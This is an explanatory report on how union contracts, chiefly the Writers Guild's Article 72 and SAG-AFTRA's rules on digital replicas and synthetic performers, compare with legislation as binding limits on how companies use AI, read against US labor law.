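# Union Contracts and Employee Pressure as Limits on AI Companies, Compared with Legislation

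## What makes a limit on AI binding

AI reaches most people through developers, such as Google and OpenAI, which build the models, and deployers, such as film studios, newspapers and insurers, which use AI systems in their business. Governments have begun to regulate both, and employees of these companies have also pressed for limits. Some have bargained for contract clauses through a union. Others have used a legal right to be consulted, signed open letters, refused assignments, resigned, or reported what they knew to a regulator.

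These limits vary greatly in strength, and the wording of a promise is a poor guide to how firm it is. It is more useful to ask whom the limit binds, who can complain when someone breaks it, who decides whether the complaint is right, what remedy that person can order, and how the limit can end or change.

Larkfield, an invented insurer, employs claims adjusters to decide which claims to pay. It promises that only a human adjuster, never an AI system, will reject a claim. It first posts the promise on its website as one of its "AI principles". A few years later, the adjusters' union gets the same sentence into its contract. Later still, the state legislature makes it law for all insurers.

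| | Published principle | Contract clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Larkfield, as far as it chooses | Larkfield, for the work its unionized adjusters do | Every insurer in the state |
| Who can complain? | Anyone, but nobody has to answer | The union | Whoever the legislature picks: a regulator, sometimes the customer |
| Who decides? | Larkfield's managers | A private judge whom both sides accept | A regulator or a court |
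| What is the remedy? | Bad publicity, departing staff | An order to comply, back pay for adjusters who lost work | Fines, court orders, sometimes damages |
| How can it end? | Larkfield edits the page | The contract expires, or the union agrees to a change | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down |

A company's published principles seem to be the least binding kind of limit. Still, staff can quote them to their managers, and laws against deceptive advertising may apply to a promise that was flatly false. Google's published AI principles were a limit of this kind.

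The contract and the statute are more evenly matched than they look. The statute protects customers directly, whereas a customer whose claim the software rejected has no standing under the contract, and the union could trade the clause away for a raise in the next round of talks without asking customers. But if only the regulator can enforce the statute, and it has few inspectors, the adjusters may be a stronger check on Larkfield because they can see which claims never reach them.

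### How a US collective agreement comes about

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets terms for all the workers it covers. In most of the US private sector, the governing law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), administers it.

The National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organize, to bargain through representatives they choose, and to act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. It covers professionals as well as manual workers, so a salaried machine-learning researcher with a doctorate has the same basic right to organize as a cleaner. It excludes independent contractors, such as freelancers who label training data, and supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, fire, assign or direct other employees on the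 company's behalf. The supervisor exclusion could apply to many senior people at an AI developer.

Organizing starts with a bargaining unit, the group of workers that a union will represent. The NLRB or one of its regional directors decides which jobs belong in it and holds a vote. If the union wins, it represents everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it and those who never join. The employer can also recognize a union voluntarily.

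Once a union represents its workers, an employer must bargain with it. The employer has to meet the union at reasonable times, negotiate in good faith, provide information relevant to the talks, and sign any agreement the two sides reach. Refusing to do any of this is an unfair labor practice, meaning a violation of US labor law by an employer or a union, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles such cases. A union can use the employer's duty to provide information to ask how a new AI system will affect its members' jobs.

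The Act does not force either side to concede a point, however. If honest bargaining reaches a deadlock, called an impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, as the NLRB explains in *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. The union can respond by striking. The duty to bargain therefore brings a proposed AI clause into negotiations, but the outcome depends mostly on the union's strength.

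Once an employer and a union sign a contract, the employer cannot change its terms without the union's consent. The union usually accepts a no-strike clause, which forbids strikes while the contract lasts, because the contract gives it another way to enforce the terms. A worker or union representative who thinks the employer has broken the agreement files a grievance, a formal complaint that goes up through the ranks of management. If managers reject it, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, where a private judge accepted by both sides makes a binding decision. Courts seldom reconsider the merits of that decision.

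An arbitrator's power comes from the contract, so its wording matters a great deal. If Larkfield let an AI system recommend refusals and adjusters approved one every four seconds, the arbitrator would have to decide whether the AI system had "rejected" those claims. The arbitrator would look at the text, what the two sides said when they negotiated it, and how they had behaved since. The union would have a much easier case if the contract required an adjuster to read the file.

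Collective agreements run for a fixed term, often three years. A party that wants to end or change one must give 60 days' written notice and offer to negotiate. According to the NLRB, the terms on pay and working conditions continue after the agreement expires while the parties bargain over a new one. But the duty to arbitrate new disputes generally lapses along with the no-strike clause, and an employer that bargains to a genuine impasse can then impose its final offer. Larkfield could drop its promise this way, at the risk of a strike.

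### What an employer has to bargain over

The duty to bargain covers only "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. On these subjects, the employer may not act alone until it has bargained to agreement or impasse, and either side may hold out for what it wants. Any other lawful matter is a permissive subject, which either side can decline to discuss.

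The distinction between what a party can insist on in bargaining and what it can only propose comes from the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp* (1958). In 1953 the company, a manufacturer in Ohio, refused to sign any contract that lacked two clauses. One required a secret vote of all employees, including those outside the union, on the company's last offer before any strike. The other recognized only the union's local branch, although the NLRB had certified the national union. The workers struck for more than six weeks and then gave in. The NLRB found that the company's insistence amounted to a refusal to bargain, and the Court agreed. Both clauses were lawful, and the company could propose them and enforce them if the unions agreed. But neither was about terms of employment, so the company could not refuse to sign a contract without them.

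The vote on the ballot clause was five to four. Justice Harlan, writing for three of the dissenters, could not see what bargaining meant if a party could propose a point but was not allowed to insist on it. The objection has some force, since nobody can say exactly where firm argument becomes insistence. The rule has survived, and it restrains unions as well as employers like Borg-Warner.

The Supreme Court considered how far the phrase extends in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A New York company supplied about 35 cleaning and maintenance workers to a Brooklyn nursing home. It was losing money on a weekly fee of $250, asked for $500, and gave notice that it would end the contract when the home did not pay. The workers had voted for a union four months earlier. The union asked for a delay to bargain, but the company refused and dismissed the workers.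 The NLRB and an appeals court sided with the union. The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two.

Justice Blackmun's majority opinion sorted management decisions by how closely they relate to employment. Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about the employment relationship, and employers must bargain over them. Advertising, financing, and "product type and design" have only "an indirect and attenuated impact" on it. The decision to drop the nursing home fell in between, because it destroyed jobs but the company made it purely for profit. For such decisions, the Court required bargaining only where the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. It thought the burden was greater here, because a company closing an operation may need speed or secrecy, and a union could use a legal right to bargain over the closure mainly to cause delay.

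The workers still had one right, which matters a lot for AI. Even when an employer need not bargain over a decision, it must bargain over the effects "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The cleaning company had already accepted this part of the NLRB's order and agreed on severance pay with the union.

Under the two cases, an employer's duty to bargain over AI is fairly clear at the two extremes and unclear in between. Monitoring staff with AI, scoring their performance with it, and disciplining people who will not use it are very likely mandatory subjects of bargaining, because they involve rules about work. A deployer that has decided to automate a department must bargain over the effects, such as severance, retraining, transfers and the order of layoffs. The gains that the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November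 2026) credits to unions so far, such as limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement, fit this pattern.

It is unclear whether a company must bargain over a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who would do the same work under similar conditions. Replacing adjusters with software resembles this, since the work still needs doing and the usual motive is to save on wages. But the Court also relied on the company making no capital investment, and an AI project may involve a large one. The majority in *First National Maintenance* expressly left open decisions about automation, plant relocations and sales of a business, which are to be judged "on their particular facts". The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* warns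 employers that the boundary of the duty to bargain "may present a difficult legal question".

What a developer builds and for whom, including whether to train a larger model, release it, or license it to an army, is well outside the subjects a company must bargain over. In *First National Maintenance*, the Supreme Court found that a company had no duty to bargain over its decision to drop a customer, even though 35 people lost their jobs. Taking on a new customer normally eliminates no jobs, so the argument for requiring bargaining is weaker still. A union can propose a clause on these decisions, and the clause is binding if the company agrees to it. But the union cannot hold up a contract to get one, and the NLRB lists striking over issues unrelated to employment terms among the things unions may not do.

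Unions have some room to frame demands as matters of working conditions. A demand that the company sell nothing to armies is about customers, but a demand that no employee be disciplined for declining military work is about assignments and discipline, which look much more like working conditions. A similar dispute arises under British law. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind says its London staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

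Legislatures can also change which subjects employers must bargain over. State law governs bargaining by state and local government employees, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants states to make AI and new technology a mandatory subject of that bargaining.

### Enforcement and coverage

The duty to bargain is weakly enforced. The NLRB can order an employer to resume bargaining, and in *Fibreboard* the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate workers with back pay. But employers who violate the National Labor Relations Act face no monetary penalties, and their workers receive no compensatory damages, as the Economic Policy Institute, which favors stronger unions, points out. A possible back-pay order some years later may not deter a company that expects large savings from automation.

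The NLRB also needs at least three of its five members to decide cases. It went 345 days without that quorum after President Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed two more nominees, including a third Republican, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would start reconsidering union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. A written AI clause is useful to a union partly because arbitration does not depend on who sits on the board, so the union can take a grievance to an arbitrator even when the NLRB lacks a quorum.

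Few American workers have a union that could negotiate a contract for them. Unions represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). In the private sector, they represented 6.8 percent. The total includes 1.8 million workers who are covered by a union contract but are not members. Union members made up 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers, down from 20.1 percent in 1983.

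The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 4.4 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations were unionized in 2025, about 285,000 people out of 6.5 million. The 2024 figure was 4.7 percent, but the difference is too small to show a decline, particularly because the government shutdown left the survey without data for October 2025. The category also includes programmers at banks, hospitals and public agencies, so the rate at AI companies could be quite different.

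Pay may partly explain why the share is so low. Across the whole workforce, full-time workers with union representation had median earnings of $1,386 a week in 2025, against $1,174 for those without. In computer occupations, workers with representation earned less, at $1,654 against $2,045. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that these medians do not adjust for differences in employer, region or seniority. Unionized programmers may simply be more common in government offices than at technology companies.

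## The Hollywood writers' agreement

Screenwriters are in a much stronger bargaining position than most programmers, because one union contract covers the major American film and television studios. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which consists of a West and an East union, negotiates this contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The agreement sets minimum fees and the rules on screen credit, and agents for sought-after writers negotiate higher fees.

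The Guild struck for 148 days in 2023. Pay was a large part of the dispute. The Guild asked for raises of 6, 5 and 5 percent over three years, the studios offered 4, 3 and 2, and they settled on 5, 4 and 3.5 for most minimum fees (WGA, 2023). AI was a newer subject, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in late 2022. The studios at first refused to put AI protections on the table, according to John Rogers, co-chair of the Guild's AI committee, quoted in the Guild's magazine (Henerson, 2026). The settlement runs to 94 pages (Los Angeles Times, *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?*, 2023), about three of which are a new Article 72 on generative AI.

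### The terms of Article 72

The article, which WGA (2023) published in full, covers systems such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from data and use them to produce content. It does not cover the older software that studios use for visual effects.

Much of the agreement's effect comes from its definition of "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that writers produce. Fees, credits and residuals (payments for reusing a film or episode) all depend on this term. The studios agreed that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that its output therefore cannot be literary material. A studio may still generate as many scripts as it likes with AI, but it cannot use them to reduce what a human writer earns. Fortune (2023) reported this as a rule that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, which could be misread as a ban on AI scripts.

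Article 72 also does not require a studio to hire a writer. Other terms from the same strike do more to protect writers' jobs, but only on series, not feature films. According to WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, after ordering a season, a studio must convene a room of at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for a longer season, unless a single writer writes every episode.

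If a studio gives a writer AI-generated text and instructs the writer to base a script on it, the studio must tell the writer that AI produced the text. Because the disclosure goes to the writer, the Guild may learn of it only if the writer gets in touch. The Guild's guide for members, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the duty as also covering material that incorporates AI-generated text, but the contract's wording is narrower and refers to written material "produced by" generative AI. An executive who asks a chatbot for plot ideas, reworks them by hand and sends them as notes would probably not have to disclose anything, and the writer would have little chance of finding out.

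A studio may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates script material. It may require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism detector. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The studio can refuse, for instance because AI text could weaken its copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. If the studio consents, the result counts as the writer's own literary material and earns the full fee.

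Each side can therefore keep AI out of the writer's own work, though the writer's right is easier to get around. A studio can quietly prefer writers who volunteer to use AI without requiring anyone to use it, and a writer who was passed over for this reason would find it hard to prove a grievance. LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labor relations consultancy, argued that the language protects the studios as much as the writers. That is a fair description of the rules on consent and copyright, but less so of the rules on pay.

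### When a studio hands a writer an AI draft

Suppose a studio has an AI system write a complete screenplay for a film that will cost $5 million or more, then hires a writer to rewrite it. Article 72 gives almost exactly this example. A writer who reworks another person's script normally gets a rewrite fee, which is at least $46,152 in the year from May 2026, according to AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). But the AI draft does not count as "assigned material", meaning existing work that the studio gives a writer to build on. The studio must therefore pay the minimum for a screenplay, $103,822, plus $23,077 because the writer started with no assigned material. The total, $126,899, matches the figure for an original screenplay in WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026).

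So the studio pays this writer as much as if the AI draft did not exist, and $80,747 more than if the draft had counted as a script. For lower-budget films, the corresponding minimums are $61,990 and $30,273. In television, a writer who turns an AI-generated story into an hour-long network prime-time script must get at least $47,460, the rate for story and script together, instead of the $31,225 minimum for the script alone. Because these are minimums, the rule matters most to writers who are paid at or near them.

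If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the script, that writer gets an ordinary rewrite fee, because there is now a human-written script to rewrite. The first writer's version counts in deciding the credits.

The AI draft also cannot be "source material", the category for a novel or other work on which a script is based. Source material can cost a television writer money because an episode based on it usually carries a "Teleplay by" credit instead of "Written by". Until 2026, a "Teleplay by" credit paid only about two-thirds of the fixed residual. In its FAQ on the 2026 agreement, the WGA lists the first-year residual for an hour-long episode on one of the largest streaming services as $23,216 for "Teleplay by" and $33,514 for "Written by". The 2026 agreement pays the full amount for a "Teleplay by" credit as long as nobody else has a story credit. The AI rule therefore protects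 less of a television writer's income than it did in 2023, although it still protects the credit.

Finally, the writer stays eligible for "separated rights", which give the author of an original story a continuing interest in it, including payments for sequels. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), in a Harvard law journal, credits these terms with easing some of the Guild's main fears.

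The rules apply only to AI material that nobody has "previously published or exploited", so a studio could get around them by publishing an AI-written novella and then hiring a writer to adapt it. For a high-budget film, the studio would save the $23,077 supplement and the writer could lose the separated rights. The studios promised not to publish AI material for the purpose of evading the article, but the Guild would have to prove that purpose.

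### Compliance since 2023

Article 72 appears to be untested, with no public report of a grievance or arbitration under it as of early December 2026. The WGA's AI page, which the Guild updated on November 13, lists court briefs, letters and endorsements of bills, but no contract claims. The Guild could have settled a complaint privately. If a complaint isn't settled, an arbitrator from a list in the contract would decide it.

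Article 72 also entitles the Guild to meet with each studio at least twice a year, under a confidentiality agreement, to discuss the studio's use of AI. Henerson reports that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with it. Henerson's article describes only the 2023 terms, so it may not reflect the latest practice.

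The fee rule could explain this record, since a studio pays its first writer the same fee whether or not it supplies an AI draft. But even without a union, studios would have reason to avoid scripts they may not be able to copyright. The Guild's information is also limited, because it comes from the studios themselves and from writers who report what they encounter.

Article 72 does not cover every use of AI. It does not mention transcription, for example, but the Guild tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because it considers a transcript free written work. This advice is based on the Guild's older campaign against unpaid writing.

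### Training on writers' scripts

The 2023 agreement did not settle whether studios or AI developers may train AI systems on writers' scripts. Both sides acknowledged that the law was uncertain and reserved their rights. For example, Article 72 preserves the argument that training falls within the rights some television writers keep in their scripts, and lets the Guild make that argument for them.

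Rogers told LAist that the clause would let the Guild intervene if a studio tried it. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote that the agreement "merely reserves" the right to object, which is closer to the text. Still, the reservation has some value, because without it a studio could argue that the Guild had given up that right in bargaining.

Another difficulty is that studios generally own the copyright in writers' scripts, so the studio, not the writer, has the claim if a developer copies one without permission. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to act against what it calls the theft of writers' work. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the East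 union now also gives members free software, made by Cloak, that scrambles scripts for AI models but leaves them readable to people.

The 2026 agreement added one paragraph on training. Under the memorandum from WGA (2026), a studio must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses literary material to a "non-affiliated third party" for training and receives compensation, provided that the system is "public-facing" and "commercially available" and the purpose is to create new outputs. If the Guild asks, the studio must then meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

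The notice requirement does not cover a studio that trains its own model on scripts it owns or licenses scripts to a sister company. The signatories include Amazon Studios and Apple Development, whose parent companies both build AI models, so Amazon's studio could pass scripts to Amazon's model developers without telling the Guild. A studio could also hire an outside firm to build a private model for its own staff without giving notice, because that model would not be public-facing. The requirement also does not apply when a developer scrapes scripts without a license.

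Even when the clause applies, it sets no deadline, and the duty arises when the studio grants the license. The Guild may therefore learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The Guild cannot block the deal, and the studio does not have to pay writers anything.

The WGA's summary of the deal describes the clause as covering licenses of scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", meaning finished films and episodes, but the memorandum mentions only literary material. A company training a video generator would want the footage far more than the script, so this difference could lead to the first real dispute over the clause. The WGA acknowledges in the summary that the memorandum prevails if the two differ.

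The same paragraph now preserves the companies' rights under the National Labor Relations Act as well as the Guild's. A studio can presumably still argue that it need not bargain over licensing its library, because that is a business decision like those in *First National Maintenance*. The Guild could answer that payment for reuse is a form of wages, and writers' contracts have long provided for such payment.

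The value of the notice depends heavily on the copyright cases. If courts decide that training on protected work is fair use, which needs no permission, developers will have little reason to buy licenses and the Guild will receive few notices. If courts require licenses, the studios may have a valuable new source of income, and the Guild will at least know about some of the deals when it asks for a share.

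| What a studio might do | Position under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|
| Treat an AI system as a writer for pay or credit | Forbidden |
| Pay only a rewrite fee for work on an unpublished AI screenplay | Forbidden |
| Require a writer to generate script material with AI | Forbidden |
| Give a writer an AI draft as the basis for a script | Allowed, with disclosure to the writer |
| Use AI in developing or producing films | Allowed, with twice-yearly meetings if the Guild asks |
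| Sell an outside developer a license to train a public commercial model on scripts | Allowed, with notice to the Guild and a meeting if it asks |
| Train an in-house model on scripts, or license them to a sister company | No notice required; both sides reserve their legal rights |
| Film an AI script without hiring a writer | No ban in Article 72; staffing rules limit this for series |

### The 2026 bargain

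The studios and the Guild reached the 2026 agreement on April 4, almost a month before the old contract expired. *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reported that the talks took less than a month. Members approved the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456. It runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030.

The Guild's priority was its health fund. Fewer jobs meant that more writers were drawing on extended coverage, for which nobody pays contributions, while the cost of in-network care had risen 13 percent a year since 2019. According to the WGA's summary, a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to generate enough contributions to cover the average cost of care, and many who qualified for coverage earned less. The new agreement should bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In 2017,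 when the Guild last sought a rescue of this kind, it won a projected $66 million over three years. Writers are also paying more. For example, the most a member can owe in a year for in-network care rises from $1,000 to $2,500 in 2027.

The ratification announcement (WGA, 2026) lists gains in health contributions, minimum fees, streaming residuals and protection against unpaid work, but does not include the AI notice among them. Michele Mulroney, president of WGA West, defended the contract as a way to make the health fund sustainable while the industry was shrinking and health costs were climbing. The Guild also kept every AI protection from 2023 without a strike.

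Some critics on the left thought the Writers Guild had settled too easily. *Writers Guild of America suddenly announces new contract with studios* (Wells, 2026) called the deal a "preemptive capitulation". It appeared in a Trotskyist outlet that wants rank-and-file committees to take over from union officials. Two months later, the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) extended the charge of betrayal to the actors' union contract.

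The outlet is hostile to union leaders, and nine in ten voting members backed the deal, so its criticism calls for some caution. On AI, though, the criticism has some substance. The Guild won a requirement that studios give notice and hold talks, with large exceptions, but no fee, veto or limit on in-house AI training. It is much less clear that a strike would have won more. Studios that were already making fewer shows could probably have endured a strike more easily, and members worried about health coverage had a lot to lose.

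In its FAQ, the WGA says the negotiating committee accepted a four-year contract, a year longer than usual, to get the increases in health contributions. As a result, the Guild cannot formally call for new AI terms until early 2030 unless the studios agree to reopen them sooner.

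## The actors' agreements

Studios can use AI to make a digital replica, which copies a particular actor's voice or likeness, or a synthetic performer, which looks and sounds human but doesn't copy any particular person. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress".

A replica is always based on a real person, who can refuse permission and ask for money. Nobody can do that for a synthetic performer, and if a studio casts one, the actor who would have played the part may never learn that the part existed. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, therefore has to protect its members from synthetic performers in some other way. By its own count, the union represents about 160,000 people. It bargains with the film studios through the AMPTP, as the writers do, and has separate contracts for commercials and video games.

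### Consent and pay for replicas

The union won its main rules on replicas in 2023, after a strike from July to November. They appear in the memorandum of agreement that settled the strike, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). Most of the rules cover replicas that a studio makes of an actor it has hired, typically by scanning the actor.

The studio must tell the actor about a scan at least 48 hours beforehand, or at the time of hiring if the actor is hired later than that. The actor must consent by signing a separate document or by separately signing or initialing the relevant clause of the contract. Scanning time counts as work time. If the actor comes in only for the scan, the studio usually owes a day's pay.

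Even after an actor agrees to be scanned, the studio needs separate consent to put the replica into a scene the actor never performed, with a "reasonably specific description" of that use. It must also pay for the days the actor would have worked, and the actor earns residuals as if they had performed the scenes in person. If an actor who earns $2,000 a day shoots for one day, and the studio uses a replica for scenes that would have taken four more, the studio owes another $8,000. As with the writers' fee rule, the studio saves nothing on the actor's wages, although it may save on sets, travel and crew.

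The studio estimates the number of days. It must do so in good faith and use objective criteria, but the actor has little to check the estimate against.

The rule does more for actors who work by the day than for those with a guaranteed fee. In the agreement's example, a major-role performer on an hour-long episode works for three days while a replica does the equivalent of three more. The fee would have covered all six days, so the actor gets nothing extra. Actors on Schedule F, a flat-fee contract for higher-paid film actors, get nothing extra either.

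Studios do not need consent to use a replica if the scene stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or to make ordinary post-production changes to costume, timing or sound. The exempt changes include "an adjustment in dialogue", with no limit on its size.

A studio that wants to reuse a replica in a different film must obtain new consent and negotiate a new fee, which cannot be lower than the minimum for a day's work. It may not collect this consent when it hires the actor, except for named sets of films such as a trilogy. The timing matters because an actor who wants a job is unlikely to refuse anything in the hiring paperwork. For the original film, however, the studio can put the consent clause in the employment contract, and an actor who objects may lose the part.

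Background actors, or extras, have similar rights. A studio also may not use their replicas in place of the extras it must hire on union terms for a scene.

If a studio breaks these rules, the union can take the studio to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money. An actor whose replica appears in a scene without consent cannot use the contract to have the scene cut, though state laws on digital replicas may offer other remedies.

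The 2026 agreement took effect on July 1 and closed several gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a digest for actors' agents, summarizes the changes below.

| Situation | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Studio builds a replica from footage of the actor, with no scan | Unclear, because the definition required the actor's "physical participation" | Same consent and pay as for a scanned replica |
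| Studio uses a replica it did not make, such as one the actor already owned | Consent and benefit contributions, but no minimum fee | At least the minimum for a day's work, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Studio uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Studio claims that a change keeps to the scene "as scripted" | No rule on which script counts | Only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene |
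| Actors are on strike | No express rule | No use of a replica where the studio needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Studio transfers a replica to another company | No express rule | Studio stays responsible, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the rules, including arbitration |

The strike rule protects the union's main source of power, since a studio with replicas could otherwise keep filming during a strike. But it covers only uses that need consent, so a studio could probably still finish scenes that stay close to the script. Without the rule on transfers, a studio could give its replicas to a firm that had not signed the contract and had no obligations to the actors.

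Studios must now also have an "articulable business reason" before they ask to scan an actor, but they need not volunteer what it is.

### Video games and Darth Vader

The union's video game contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, followed a strike that began in July 2024. Members ratified it in July 2025, and it runs to 2028. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the AI terms are perhaps the most significant addition.

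The agreement requires companies to report on their use of replicas. Film actors can see how a studio used their likeness by watching the finished film, but a game can generate new lines for every player, and only the company knows how many it has generated.

In May 2025, while the strike was still on, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its game Fortnite. Players soon tricked the character into swearing in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, and Epic had to issue a fix, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*.

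Before he died, Jones agreed to this kind of use by signing a deal that let the company Respeecher reuse his archived recordings, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. Requiring consent and pay only for the copied actor would not have helped the other voice actors who had earned money by imitating Vader in video games. Epic no longer needed them for Fortnite.

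On May 19, 2025, the union filed an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union alleged that the company had changed working terms without notice and had "failed and refused to bargain in good faith", according to the filing quoted in the Associated Press' *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI*. In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA supported the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, but objected to the company replacing human performers without bargaining first. *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, also describes the dispute as mainly about process rather than technology.

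The charge rested on the general duty to bargain, not on an AI clause. Llama Productions could have answered that a character's sound is a product design decision, which is left to management under *First National Maintenance*. The union could have compared the change to *Fibreboard*, since the company still needed a voice for Vader but had stopped using people to provide it. A ruling might have clarified when employers must bargain before replacing workers with AI.

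As of early December 2026, no ruling or settlement appears to be public. The union filed the charge while the NLRB had no quorum. Epic kept developing the technology, and in April 2026 it introduced a feature that lets Fortnite creators add AI characters that talk with players, as Carcasole reports in an update.

### The price of a synthetic performer

The 2023 film and television agreement contained a weak rule on synthetic performers. A studio that used one in place of an actor in a human role had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that the studio could offer nothing, as long as it bargained in good faith. The rule did not apply to non-human characters, which studios had long created with computers.

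It also had an odd exception. If a studio's prompt named a real actor and a facial feature, and the resulting character had recognizably that actor's eyes or mouth, the studio had to get the actor's consent and bargain with them. The studio then owed the union no further discussion, even though the character could still take the part from a different actor.

The union got a fixed price in its 2025 commercials contract, which it negotiated with the Joint Policy Committee, the advertising industry's bargaining representative. SAG-AFTRA (2025) published the signed memorandum on May 8, 2025. The contract runs for three years from April 1, 2025, according to a SAG-AFTRA summary.

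Under this contract, a producer that uses a synthetic performer in a commercial alongside at least one human principal, meaning an actor in a featured on-camera role, must pay 1.5 session fees. A session fee is an actor's pay for a day of filming. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the payment is due within 30 days of the first airing, along with contributions to the union's pension and health plans. Human actors also receive use fees when the commercial airs and holding fees that keep it available for more airings.

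Actors often earn far more from use fees than from filming, so the deterrent depends on whether a synthetic performer also triggers these fees. DLA Piper's wording is ambiguous, but it seems most natural to read it as requiring benefit contributions on the use and holding fees a human would have earned, but not the fees themselves.

Suppose the session fee were $1,000, which is not the contract's actual rate, and contributions were 20 percent. A human who earned another $9,000 in use and holding fees over a long campaign would cost the producer $12,000, including $2,000 in contributions. A synthetic performer would cost $3,600, which is $1,500 plus 20 percent of $10,500 (the $1,500 plus the $9,000 in fees a human would have earned). The human would be cheaper only if the use and holding fees came to less than $600.

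On the other reading, the producer also owes the use and holding fees, so a synthetic performer would cost $600 more than a human on minimum rates, however long the commercial ran. On the more natural reading, the fee mainly discourages the use of synthetic performers in commercials that air briefly, and a large advertiser could save a lot of money by using synthetic performers.

The terms for replicas are clearer. An actor whose replica appears in a commercial earns the same use and holding fees as one who performed in person. The fixed price also does not cover commercials with only synthetic performers, which fall under a separate provision.

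### How the 2026 film and television rule works

Before the 2026 film talks, observers expected the union to seek a fixed payment from the studios too, in a proposal that became known as the "Tilly Tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a union member's wage for the part into a compensation fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

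The two sides agreed on a test and a procedure instead. Suppose a studio wants an AI-generated bartender to deliver six lines in a film.

1. **The studio checks whether the bartender is covered.** The 2026 agreement shortens "synthetic performer" to "Synthetic". The rule applies if the bartender looks like a real person, resembles no identifiable actor and has no human voice. If the studio hired an actor to supply the voice, the bartender would fall outside the definition, even though nobody played the part on screen.
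2. **The studio compares the bartender with a human actor.** It has to show that the Synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film. A human could easily play a bartender, so the studio would struggle to name an artistic benefit.
3. **The studio compares the bartender with a replica.** Suppose the script has the bartender die in an explosion, and the studio argues that the scene is too dangerous for a person. It must still explain why it could not use a replica of a union actor, who could refuse and would receive pay.
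4. **The studio notifies the union and bargains.** The agreement sets a strict schedule. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, including any arbitration.
5. **The union can go to arbitration.** If the studio has broken any of these commitments, the union may seek damages that are not necessarily limited to what a human would have earned in the part.

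The comparison with a replica may be the most important part of the rule. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between replicas and synthetic performers in what they can do. If so, a studio can rarely find a scene that only a Synthetic could do. Crabtree-Ireland gave a character who is synthetic in the story as an example of a plausible exception.

Insiders told TheWrap that neither side has defined "significant additional value". The biggest open question is whether lower costs count. The value has to go "to the motion picture", which suggests that a saving for the producer is not enough. But a studio could argue that it put the savings into better effects, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

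Removing the limit on damages gives the rule much of its force. Suppose a human would have earned $5,000 as the bartender. If an arbitrator could award no more than that, a studio that ignored the rule and lost in arbitration would pay only what it would have paid an actor, and it would pay nothing if the union never noticed. Under the 2026 terms, the studio could have to pay more than it saved.

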